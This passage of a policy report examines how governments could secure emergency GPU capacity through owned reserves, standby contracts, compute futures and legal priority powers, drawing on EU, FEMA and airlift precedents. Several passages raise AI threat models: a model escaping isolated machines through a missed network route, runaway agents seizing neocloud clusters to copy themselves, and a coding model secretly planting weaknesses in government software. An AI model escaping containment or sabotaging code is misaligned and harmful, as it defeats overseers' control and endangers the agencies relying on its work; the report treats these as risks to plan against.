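The EU Cybersecurity Reserve buys people's time, through private security companies that agree in advance to help with serious cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives the budget as €36 million, and CADE's *ENISA to manage the new EU cybersecurity reserve* says it has to last three years.

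ENISA selects the companies through public tenders. They must also pass a check that they are controlled by owners from EU member states or other eligible countries. A hospital or power company under attack cannot call them directly. According to eeNews Europe's *ENISA to manage €36m EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, requests go through each country's cyber crisis authority or incident response team, while CERT-EU, a central team, handles those from EU institutions. ENISA then assesses each request.

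The EU Cybersecurity Reserve was due to start operating by late 2025, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* describes the reserve's rules but reports no deployment so far, so it is not yet known how quickly its experts would arrive.

The reserve is small for the area it covers. If an expert costs €1,500 a day, €12 million a year buys 8,000 days of work, or about 36 full-time experts. They would be useful if one country's hospitals were under attack, but would be spread very thin if a flaw like the one in PHP threatened all 27 member states in the same week.

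The best feature of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve is that if no incident uses up the days ENISA has bought, the companies can spend them on preparedness services, such as helping to prevent attacks (ENISA, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). A compute contract could likewise let the government spend part of an unused retainer on GPU-hours for rehearsals or for checking its own software. Finance ministries would find such a contract easier to defend after several years without an incident.

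### Tarps, meals and debris

FEMA, the US disaster agency, has the most experience with contracts signed in advance. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required FEMA to arrange them. Most set a minimum quantity the government must buy and a maximum it may order, and FEMA owes payment for most goods and services only when it orders them.

Three hurricanes and the California wildfires tested these contracts in 2017. *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers spent about $4.5 billion through advance contracts, more than half of their contract spending on those disasters. Most of the $4.5 billion paid for services such as clearing debris and rebuilding roads.

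Some of the contracts for goods worked badly. FEMA had agreements with three small companies for tarpaulins to cover damaged roofs, and a clause mentioned delivering up to 150,000 within 96 hours. FEMA did not hold the companies to the clause because it did not expect them to store tarpaulins for it. It signed two new contracts after the storms, but neither supplier delivered what it had promised. One could not find enough tarpaulins, and FEMA stopped the other over doubts about quality.

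FEMA's meal suppliers had no capacity left after Hurricane Harvey, the first of the three storms. After Hurricane Maria, FEMA had to sign new contracts with looser nutritional requirements. Two existing suppliers won new contracts, at different prices from their earlier ones.

Contracts also expired before FEMA had replaced them. One, which provided telephone and data services for staff at disaster sites, lapsed in June 2014, and FEMA did not arrange another until January 2015. FEMA could not tell auditors why, because of staff turnover and poor records. A government that signs a standby contract for GPUs and then waits years for an incident could easily lose its access to them in the same way.

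The contracts have since become more common, and FEMA had 109 of them in the 2024 financial year. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2025) describes one that worked well, a $47 million contract for a call centre serving survivors of Hurricane Ian. It set targets for staffing and answer times, and FEMA deducted 1 percent from an invoice when the company had too few staff. The company invested in quality control to avoid further deductions. On another contract, worth about $118 million, FEMA said its only oversight records had been on one employee's laptop, which the agency wiped when the employee left.

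State and local governments have had mixed results with their own contracts for clearing debris. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) cites one government that said its contractor started within 48 hours of a disaster. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, debris quickly overwhelmed another government's contractors, and one state lost contractors to a neighbour that had raised the prices it paid. The governments that had such contracts still thought them worthwhile. Three governments without them could not afford a readiness fee, and officials in two of those thought their state laws forbade contracts they might never use.

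FEMA may now be less able to manage its contracts. Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says* reports that more than 4,300 employees, about 17 percent of the workforce, left in one financial year.

### Regular use and realistic tests

Some airlines found activation easier because they had experience of working for the military. Constant commercial use keeps a cloud company's GPUs in working order, but it does not give the company experience of working for the government. A government could provide that experience by running some routine work, such as evaluations of new models, with the standby provider all year. Government staff would then already have working accounts and know whom to call.

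Routine work does not prepare contractors for unusual requests. The airlines had expected to carry troops and were surprised by the evacuation of Afghan civilians. Some of their representatives later asked for evacuation training. The operators of a cluster that trains advertising models every day may be equally unprepared to isolate a model that is trying to escape, so the exercises should include that case.

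The Air Force runs a readiness exercise with each airline every two years. This may be often enough for aircraft that stay in service for decades, but in two years an operator can replace a GPU cluster's chips and most of its software. GPU tests are cheap enough to run much more often. At $4 per GPU-hour, a full day on 512 GPUs costs about $49,000. To test its 96-hour clause, FEMA would have had to buy a large number of tarpaulins, though a visit to the suppliers' warehouses would have revealed the problem for less.

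A test by one customer cannot show whether a provider could serve all its customers at once. FEMA's meal suppliers met demand after one hurricane but had nothing left for the next. Several agencies or allied governments should therefore test the same cloud company on the same day at least once. The company would have to interrupt more customers than usual, and the governments would need to pay for that.

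### Inspection with consequences

Both the air fleet and the Bayview plant in Baltimore had outside inspectors. American law requires airlines to pass safety inspections before they carry troops on charter flights, and the Air Force surveys each airline in the fleet every two years. An airline that fails can lose the military business it joined the fleet to get. At Bayview, regulators and AstraZeneca both found serious faults, but production continued until the plant had spoiled millions more doses. An inspector of a compute reserve therefore needs both access to the building and the power to suspend the retainer.

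Many faults in a GPU cluster are easier to find and fix than faults in a vaccine. A job that crashes or runs at half speed is obvious within minutes, and staff can usually wipe the server and start again, whereas a contaminated vaccine batch is lost. Isolation faults are an exception, because a mistaken network rule can leave a route to the internet that nobody notices until a model uses it, when restarting would no longer help. Inspectors should spend most of their time checking isolation, and should try to break out of the isolated machines themselves.

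They should also check the provider's staff. Emergent staffed its rapid expansion with people who did not know the work, and a cloud company that suddenly needs cleared engineers for an accredited facility might do the same. The contract could require the company to name enough trained people in advance, much as airlines must keep four crews for each aircraft.

### What would attract a cloud company

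The air fleet's reward is harder to reproduce for computing, because government business matters less to the largest cloud companies. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $9 billion on its main cloud contract and split it equally, each of the four companies holding the contract would receive well under $1 billion a year. Amazon's cloud business took in more than $100 billion in 2024. Preference for such a contract would probably not persuade Amazon to interrupt a large AI developer's training run.

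The reward would be stronger if the government pooled all its agencies' AI spending and applied the preference to the total. It would also matter more to smaller GPU rental companies, for which a government contract could be a large part of revenue. For the largest providers, a cash retainer like the EU's preparedness fee is a more realistic incentive.

A standby contract also has to give the provider a financial reason to stay once an emergency begins. The call centre's 1 percent deductions worked because the company wanted to keep an ordinary contract in good standing. They would not have kept the debris contractors, who could earn more in the next state, or a cloud company with another customer offering twice the price.

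### Where the comparisons break down

Aircraft are much easier to substitute than AI services. When the Pentagon activated six airlines for the Afghan evacuation, seven others flew some of the missions for them, since passengers could travel just as well on another airline's aircraft. A different GPU cluster may lack the memory or software for a particular model, and no cluster can run a closed model without the developer's permission. A compute contract is therefore more like EU FAB, whose factories cannot produce anything until the EU has chosen a vaccine and agreed terms with its owner. Governments can avoid part of that delay for AI by choosing and licensing a fallback model beforehand, which is impossible for a vaccine against an unknown disease.

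A cloud company can respond faster than an airline, which has to move aircraft and crews, or a vaccine plant, which needs weeks or months to produce its first doses. It can provide access to machines without moving them, so a contract for GPUs could reasonably require a response within hours, whereas the air fleet allows a day. The shorter deadline may be necessary because some cyberattacks would be over in less time than the air fleet takes to respond.

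Replacing a withdrawn AI system could require reserve compute for months. The Pentagon, for example, allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet's 2021 activation lasted about three weeks, which would be long enough for an investigation or a burst of cyber defence. Its Gulf War activation lasted more than 180 days, from August 1990 to May 1991. Airlines could return their aircraft to ordinary routes afterwards, but a cloud company that moved a large customer off its GPUs for half a year might lose that customer to a competitor.

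None of these schemes provides much evidence about a supplier that is itself under attack or under investigation. In an AI incident, suppliers could be attacked deliberately, and their own systems could be the source of the crisis. Tarpaulin suppliers did not face deliberate attack during hurricanes, and the evacuation's organisers did not have to worry that the airlines' systems had caused the crisis.

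Standby contracts depend on how much equipment the industry has. Aviation Week's *USAF* reports a warning from the Air Force's mobility chief that manufacturers are building too few wide-body jets, which could weaken the reserve fleet. The chip industry is growing much faster, but cloud companies often sell new GPUs under multi-year contracts, sometimes before the machines are installed. A government would do better to negotiate its claim while a data centre is still being planned, before the owner has committed all of its capacity to other customers.

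## What each option costs

In 2026 the hourly price of a GPU depended heavily on how long the customer committed to renting it. Short rentals cost the most and sell out first, which is awkward for a government that may need a thousand GPUs next week and none the month after.

### Buying a GPU and keeping it running

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, still cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). That price excludes the server. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making ownership look expensive, but a buyer does have to pay for more than the card.

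For newer chips, the cost of a whole data centre is a better starting point. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or about 480,000 per gigawatt. Each GPU then costs about $104,000, including its share of the servers, network, building and cooling. Cape Fear Advisors' range for building costs gives $90,000 to $119,000 per GPU. An accredited facility for government use would probably cost more.

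SemiAnalysis found that by early 2026 customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, some of them until 2028. The shortage weakened the case of the many investors who had doubted that GPUs would earn money for long, and of the financial analysts who had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost over six years. Five years is therefore a reasonable life for a reserve that does ordinary work, but too long for one that must always run the newest models.

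A cluster of 24,000 GPUs drawing 50 megawatts uses about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one GPU all year costs about $1,500, much less than its purchase price. Staff cost more per GPU in a small cluster. Ten engineers, enough to keep two on duty at all hours, would cost $3.4 million a year at the rate in Egan and colleagues' budget for the US testing centre. That is $3,400 per GPU in a cluster of 1,000, and might be a tenth as much in a cluster of 10,000.

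Even well-funded buyers wait months for delivery. In early 2026, buyers had to wait until June or July for new clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* gives lead times of three to seven months for Blackwell PRO, a smaller card. Classified capacity takes longer. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, but the intelligence agencies were short of chips in May 2026.

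### Rents during the shortage of 2026

The rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, coding tools and video generation. Memory also became much more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators therefore delayed or abandoned new clusters, which limited supply.

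Machines were even harder to find than the rise in price suggests. On-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell GPUs on Amazon's interruptible service, and some were subletting parts of their clusters. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from the shortage, but it also sees these deals firsthand.

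The shortage lasted into the autumn. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that GPU supply had "gone to zero". Nebius, a GPU rental company, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). The spot price of renting a Blackwell B200 rose 28 percent between May and November, while the price rose 22 percent on a 12-month contract and 14 percent on a 24-month one, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

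Customers who committed for longer therefore had some protection, and they also paid less to begin with. The table converts prices collected by Cape Fear Advisors to prices per GPU-hour, assuming 480 GPUs per megawatt. The conversion is rough because the contracts date from different months and cover different chips.

| Commitment | Example | Yearly price per megawatt | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
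| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after a first period | SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, as estimated by HSBC | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| 3 years | Recent contracts of IREN, a data-centre company | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| 5 years | Contracts of IREN and Nscale | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |

So the $4 per GPU-hour assumed in the earlier examples is about right for a long contract or an older chip. A government that rented Blackwell GPUs at short notice in 2026 would have paid more than twice as much. At $10 an hour, the large investigation of a dense model would cost $2.4 million instead of $1 million.

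The market then weakened, at least for a while. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centres, cut its price for Blackwells from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour, and Anthropic returned chips (Parekh (2026), *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Brokers said some start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had overcommitted to, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. B200 rents for November as a whole were still well above May's, so it is too early to call this a glut. But a government negotiating a standby contract in December would have had much more bargaining power than in September, and it should probably try to sign when providers have unused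 machines.

Token prices fell throughout. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For unclassified work, such as searching public code for flaws or replacing an office assistant, an agency may do better to buy tokens from a surviving vendor than to rent GPUs and run a model itself. But Phillips argues that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing, so the agency should not plan on the low price lasting.

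### Three formulas and one worked case

The yearly cost of each option can be written in a line:

- Owned reserve = purchase price ÷ useful life + running costs − value of peacetime use
- Standby contract = retainer + expected use
- No reserve = expected rental + yearly chance of needing machines and finding none × the loss this causes

"Expected" means averaged over all years, including those without an incident. An owned reserve or a standby contract can also fail, so a careful planner would add the chance of failure, multiplied by the same loss, to each of the first two lines.

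Suppose a government wants 1,000 GPUs that cost $40,000 each and last four years. Owning them costs $10 million a year before electricity and staff. If the government instead rents them for 30 days every second year at $3 per GPU per hour, each incident costs $2.16 million, or about $1.1 million a year on average. These prices are close to those of H100s in 2026.

Buying and renting both cost more with Blackwells. At $104,000 each, spread over five years, the purchase comes to $20.8 million a year. Electricity adds $1.5 million and the ten engineers $3.4 million. Repairs and software, at an assumed 3 percent of the purchase price, add another $3.1 million, for a total of about $29 million. Counting interest would raise this total, and counting the building's longer life would lower it. Renting for 30 days at $10 an hour costs $7.2 million per incident, or $3.6 million a year with an average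 of one incident every two years. Owning is still about eight times as expensive as renting.

Peacetime use could close most of that gap. If the machines did useful interruptible work 80 percent of the time, and that work were worth $2.70 per GPU-hour (40 percent below a normal long-contract rate of $4.50), the government would save about $19 million a year and the net cost would fall to $10 million. If the work were worth the full $4.50, the reserve would pay for itself. These savings are real only if the government would otherwise have paid for the computing, so research jobs that nobody would have funded don't count towards them, though running those jobs may still be good policy.

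The price of a standby contract is harder to estimate because no government has published what it pays for a GPU retainer. A retainer that compensates the provider for giving interruptible customers a 40 percent discount would cost about $16 million a year. If the provider would have given that discount anyway, a retainer of 10 percent of the normal rate, or $4 million a year, might be enough. The next table assumes that the government also pays $10 an hour when it uses the machines.

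| Yearly cost of 1,000 GPUs, $ million | 30 days once in ten years | 30 days every second year | 30 days twice a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, idle in peacetime | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Owned, with peacetime work | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Standby, high retainer | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Standby, low retainer | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| No reserve, machines always available | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Owning GPUs that sit idle between incidents would be as cheap as renting only if the government needed all 1,000 of them for four months of every year. If the GPUs have steady work between incidents, owning them already costs slightly less than renting at two incidents a year.

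The last row is the cheapest at low frequencies because its figures are based on the machines being available. In March 2026 a government looking for 1,000 GPUs at short notice would almost certainly have failed to find them, but by late November it might have succeeded within days. If the chance of failure is one in two and an incident occurs every second year, having no reserve becomes more expensive than idle ownership once each failure does more than about $108 million of damage. It becomes more expensive than the standby contract with the low retainer once each failure does more than $23 million. If the government fails to find machines in one incident out of ten, these thresholds rise to about $510 million and $86 million.

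A minimum rental period would also favour a reserve. If providers rented machines only for three months or more, the government would pay about $22 million for each 30-day incident. Having no reserve would then cost $11 million a year, even if machines were always available.

Savings on rent don't justify buying 1,000 GPUs and leaving them idle. The most persuasive reason to own them is security, since none of the prices above buys machines suited to holding a dangerous model. Many of the cheaper rents come from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in GPUs. Nanos and colleagues quote a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next runaway agents will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. An agency that rented from a neocloud to investigate those agents would save money but risk letting them take over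 the provider's machines.

Availability is a weaker reason to own machines, because a good standby contract also provides it. Suppose the high-retainer contract fails in 20 percent of incidents and owned machines fail in 5 percent. Owning machines that sit idle would then be worth the extra cost only if each failure did more than roughly $130 million of damage.

### How much capacity to hold

The usual rule for sizing a reserve is to add capacity until the annual cost of the last unit equals the yearly chance of needing it multiplied by the loss it would avert. Beyond that point, another GPU costs more than it saves on average. The rule applies to the last unit because the first few usually avert far more loss than the rest.

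In an investigation, more GPUs save time. If the work takes *W* GPU-weeks, then *n* GPUs finish it in *W*/*n* weeks, and adding one more saves about *W*/*n*² weeks. Let *f* be the number of investigations a year, *L* the cost of a week's delay and *c* the yearly cost of one more GPU. The right size is where *f* × *L* × *W*/*n*² equals *c*, which gives

*n* = √(*f* × *L* × *W* ÷ *c*)

The large investigation of a dense model takes 244,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,450 GPU-weeks. One more idle GPU costs about $25,400 a year if the number of engineers stays the same. If there is an investigation every two years and each week of delay costs $5 million, the government should own about 380 GPUs, which would finish the job in a little under four weeks. Under the low-retainer contract, one more GPU costs $3,900 a year, and the same calculation gives about 960 GPUs. The expected cost of use does not affect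 either result, because an incident takes the same total GPU-hours however many machines are used.

Because the rule uses a square root, a hundredfold difference in the estimated loss changes the size of the reserve only tenfold. If a week's delay costs $500,000, the answer for owned machines falls to 120 GPUs, and at $50 million it rises to 1,200. The smaller reserve would fit in a large cupboard, while the larger would need a small data centre. At the upper end, the formula also overstates how much time extra GPUs save, because they cannot shorten the part of an investigation spent waiting.

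The calculation is different for a replacement service, because its users all want answers at once. The last GPU added to the reserve would serve the least important requests, so planners should estimate how much harm turning those requests away would do. If rationing cut traffic by a fifth and did little harm, the reserve could be a fifth smaller.

The loss is by far the least reliable number in any of these formulas. Some of it is easy to estimate. If 10,000 officials each lost half an hour a day because their AI tools were unavailable, and their time cost $60 an hour, the government would lose $300,000 per working day, or about $37 million over 180 days. But the same outage might also delay a warning of an attack. That warning could be worth nothing or many billions of dollars, and two competent analysts could easily disagree about its value by a factor of a hundred.

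The frequency of incidents that need a large investigation is also uncertain. Under the standard statistics for rare events, one such incident in a year is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in forty years to more than five a year. More years of data would normally narrow the range, but AI systems change so quickly that data from earlier years may not help much in predicting later ones.

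A government can still use the rule if it works backwards. It can take the yearly cost of a proposed reserve, calculate the smallest loss that would justify it, and ask whether officials find a loss of that size plausible. The $23 million loss needed to justify a cheap standby contract is easy to believe. Officials would need a much more specific account of what could go wrong to believe in the $510 million loss needed to justify idle GPUs in a slack market.

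### Buying during a shortage

Government buying in a shortage could raise prices for everybody else. Factories and power connections limit supply for months at a time, so each GPU that a government takes in a tight market is one that a hospital or start-up goes without. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies rushing to secure hardware before prices rise further, which makes the shortage worse. If several governments decided to build reserves in the same quarter, they could have a similar effect.

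How serious this is depends on the size of the purchase. SemiAnalysis puts a typical large deal by an AI developer at 50 to 100 megawatts, or 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs. A reserve of 1,000 GPUs would be about 4 percent of a deal at the low end of that range and is unlikely to have a noticeable effect on the market. The intelligence agencies' $9 billion request could have a larger effect. At $104,000 per GPU, it would pay for roughly 87,000, although it would have to cover other things as well.

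The objection applies most strongly to machines that sit idle. If the government rents them out on interruptible terms, or uses them for work it would otherwise have sent to a commercial cloud, it returns most of the capacity to the market. A standby contract takes no capacity off the market until the government activates it.

Having no reserve can also hurt other customers, because the government then does all its buying during the emergency. The capacity available for short rentals is mostly what is left over after long contracts are filled. A week of intensive cyber defence might need 15,000 GPUs, but in March 2026 buyers had trouble finding 64. An agency with an unlimited budget would have pushed the price up sharply and still not found enough GPUs.

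Governments can reduce the harm by contracting for capacity when servers are unsold, as some were in late November. This gives providers income when they need it and keeps governments from competing with other buyers when capacity is scarce. Governments rarely budget this way, because legislators are most willing to pay during a shortage.

### Whether forward markets would help

The U.S. federal government's AI Action Plan proposed in July 2025 that agencies help develop spot and forward markets for compute. In a spot market people buy for immediate delivery, while in a forward market they agree today on the price of something they will receive later, as airlines do with fuel. The plan aimed to let academics and start-ups obtain large-scale computing without signing long contracts, and a government planning for emergencies has much the same problem.

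CME, a large American exchange, planned to list two futures contracts on 5 October 2026, one on the rental price of H100s and the other on that of B200s (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). The launch missed that date because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, had not approved it (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The regulator extended its review to 9 November. In mid-November at least two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval for compute futures.

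Each CME contract would represent 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and would settle in cash, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). To hedge 30 days on 1,000 GPUs, a government would need 986 contracts. If it bought them at $5 per GPU-hour and the rental price rose to $10, it would receive about $3.6 million, enough to cover the increase. But the contracts would not reserve any GPUs, so if every cloud company had sold out, the government would have none to rent.

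Futures also have fixed dates, so a government that cannot predict when an incident will happen would have to hold contracts for every month and accept a loss whenever rental prices fell. An option, which gives its holder the right to buy without the duty, would fit better, and one that delivered real machines would amount to a tradable standby contract. Some companies are working on physical delivery. Compute Desk raised $45 million in November, partly for technology to deliver physical capacity (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). Even with physical delivery, investigators could not safely accept whichever cluster the market assigned them.

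Compute futures may also protect buyers less well than oil futures. An oil trader can buy a barrel today, store it and deliver it in six months, so the forward price cannot rise far above today's price plus the cost of storage. 杨 notes in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that this limit does not apply to GPU-hours, because they cannot be stored. An emergency could therefore push the spot price far above what futures prices had implied.

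A resale market might be more directly useful. Jasper Zhang, chief executive of the GPU company Hyperbolic, has proposed one where companies could sell reservations they no longer need. His concern is that a company insured against rising rents may still be stuck paying for idle machines. In an emergency, a government could buy those reservations and get actual GPUs without displacing anyone. This would depend on willing sellers, who would be easy to find in a month like November 2026 but scarce in one like March.

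Forward markets may help standby contracts most by giving both sides a public price. A government and a cloud company could set the emergency rate at, say, 10 percent above an agreed index, but they would have to choose the index carefully. In mid-October, one measure of H100 rents based on actual transactions with neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For 1,000 GPUs over 30 days, the difference is about $570,000.

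## Legal powers to take priority, and who decides to use them

If every cloud company has sold out, a government may be unable to buy GPU capacity but might still get it through a legal order. In the United States, the President can put government orders ahead of everyone else's under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Officials use this power mostly for weapons, and there is no known case of them using it to get cloud capacity in an emergency.

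### How a priority-rated order works

To make an order priority-rated under Commerce Department rules, a government buyer must include a rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the order binds the supplier under the Act. Orders rated DX, which the Pentagon reserves for its most important programmes, go ahead of those rated DO, and both go ahead of unrated orders.

A supplier must accept a rated order for something it normally sells, unless the buyer refuses the supplier's usual terms. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it must offer the earliest date it can. Suppliers normally have 10 or 15 working days to reply, but an order for emergency preparedness can require a reply within six hours if the disaster has already happened, or 12 hours if it is still approaching. The supplier then postpones other work as needed and passes the rating on to its own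 suppliers. A company building servers for the government could therefore claim priority for memory chips.

The government pays for what it orders, and the supplier may not charge it more than other customers pay for comparable orders. Customers whose work the supplier postpones get no compensation under the Act. They also have little chance of successfully suing the supplier, because the Act protects companies from damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" (quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone). Wilful disobedience is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and a possible year in prison. Prison is the better deterrent, because a provider might earn almost $1 million extra by refusing a 20-day call for 512 GPUs.

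The order must promote "national defense", which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for accidental or man-made disasters. An order responding to a serious AI incident would probably qualify, but the case would be much weaker for an order to restore a tax office's writing assistant.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition, which the statute attaches to controlling the "general distribution" of a material. The President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. One order for 512 GPUs probably would not control general distribution, but an order reserving a tenth of the country's cloud capacity would.

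### In force until 11 December

The Defense Production Act was still in force in early December 2026, but Title I was due to expire on 11 December. Congress renews it for limited periods. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), lawmakers had moved the expiry date from January to the end of September. A stopgap budget law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved it to 11 December, when regular government funding was also due to run out. On 7 December, Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had ended the weekend without a funding deal.

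Congress could also extend the Act through the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026), proposed in June, would use the bill to extend the Act to September 2031. The House committee responsible for the Act had already approved a full rewrite, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to none.

Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years: from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting of the Gulf War, and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, the government cannot issue new rated orders under the Act, but contracts it has already signed remain binding. The protection from lawsuits never expires. The armed forces can still use a priority power in the Selective Service Act of 1948, but it covers articles and materials for military use, so it would not help a civilian agency that needs a cloud service.

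### Chips, cloud services and the Vanderbilt proposal

Dodge (2024) makes the most detailed argument for using the Act to obtain computing in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Dodge argues that the President could use Title III to buy GPUs and Title I to get them ahead of other customers. In Dodge's view, GPUs should count as essential to national defence because the military uses AI and the government already classes information technology as critical infrastructure. Dodge cites the Biden administration's use of the Act in 2022 to relieve a baby formula shortage as a precedent for reading it broadly.

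Dodge proposes a permanent public cloud, but the Act's fund could pay for only a small one. Congress gave the fund $588 million in 2024, enough for about 5,700 Blackwell GPUs at the installed price of $104,000 each estimated earlier. Purchases above $50 million also need approval from Congress, although presidents frequently waive this requirement.

The paper is about buying chips and does not consider whether the government could order a cloud company to rent out machines it already runs. The law's wording supports such an order, though. The President may allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and the Commerce Department's rules let a rated order cover services. A company that rents GPUs to the public would therefore find it hard to argue that the Act does not apply. A developer that keeps a cluster for its own models has a better argument, because it does not sell what the government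 wants. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Dodge.

The power to allocate also lets the government order a set-aside, which requires a company to hold back capacity in anticipation of rated orders. A set-aside of GPUs would force providers to keep machines on standby without being paid a retainer. Officials used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. A large set-aside of GPUs would probably require the President to make findings on scarcity, and providers would have good reason to challenge it in court because they would lose rental income on every idle machine.

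### British and European powers

British ministers have broader powers that are harder to invoke. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament, and can use them to requisition property "with or without compensation". European institutions have narrower powers under the European Chips Act of 2023 and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply in May 2026.

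| Law | What the government can demand | Who starts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act | Priority for its orders of goods and services | The President or a department acting for him | None for a single order |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Almost anything, including property | Ministers, usually through the King | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval |
| European Chips Act | Priority at certain chip factories in the EU | Member states in the Council, then the Commission | A period the Council sets |
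| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Priority for goods, if the company agrees | The same | Six months, renewable |

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a British minister could in principle requisition a data centre if an emergency threatened serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law was too slow or too weak to deal with it. The Act lists disruption to communications, health services and the supply of money among the threats to human welfare, but not disruption to computing. The withdrawal of an AI model would therefore count as a threat to human welfare only if it disrupted something on the list. Ministers did not use these powers even for Covid-19, so nobody knows how well they would work on a cloud company.

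The European laws would be little help in getting GPUs. Factories in the EU do not make the leading AI chips, and the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act excludes semiconductors. Neither law gives the European Commission first claim on machines in a commercial cloud.

### What an order cannot speed up

A rated order can get an answer from the provider in six hours, but the provider still has to clear the machines, and government staff have to move data and load a model. The order does not accredit a commercial building, and it cannot supply engineers, because Title I excludes contracts of employment. An order for GPUs does not include the weights of a closed model.

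Priority powers mostly do not apply to machines abroad. The Commerce Department's rules bind companies in the United States, and an American cloud company must obey Irish and European law at its data centre in Ireland. The Pentagon has arrangements with several allies in which each country asks its companies to prioritise the other's defence orders, but these are largely voluntary and do not cover civilian emergencies.

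A standby contract can settle most of these matters beforehand. A priority rating would strengthen it by putting the government ahead of the provider's other customers and protecting the provider if those customers sued. This would be useful where a provider has promised a customer exclusive use of its reserved machines, as CoreWeave has promised Meta. A rated contract signed before a lapse would probably remain in force, although lawyers could dispute whether a new call for machines counts as carrying out an old contract. An agency with neither a contract nor a specification would have to work out what to order while the attack spread.

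Ratings should be rare, however. If ten agencies all hold DO-rated contracts with the same provider, none of them has priority over the others.

Cloud providers could also agree in advance which of them would free machines first and which would take in displaced customers. Section 708 of the Act lets the President invite competing companies to make voluntary agreements of this kind, with protection from competition law. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 2026 memorandum in which the President made the required finding, though for military supplies. Section 708 does not expire with Title I, so companies could negotiate an agreement even while Title I has lapsed.

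### One activation from first report to shutdown

Suppose a developer discovers that its coding model has been planting weaknesses in the software it writes, including software for government agencies, and withdraws the model everywhere. The government needs 512 GPUs to investigate, 1,900 to run a substitute and 1,500 to check the affected code. That is a total of 3,912, but its standby contracts provide only 2,000.

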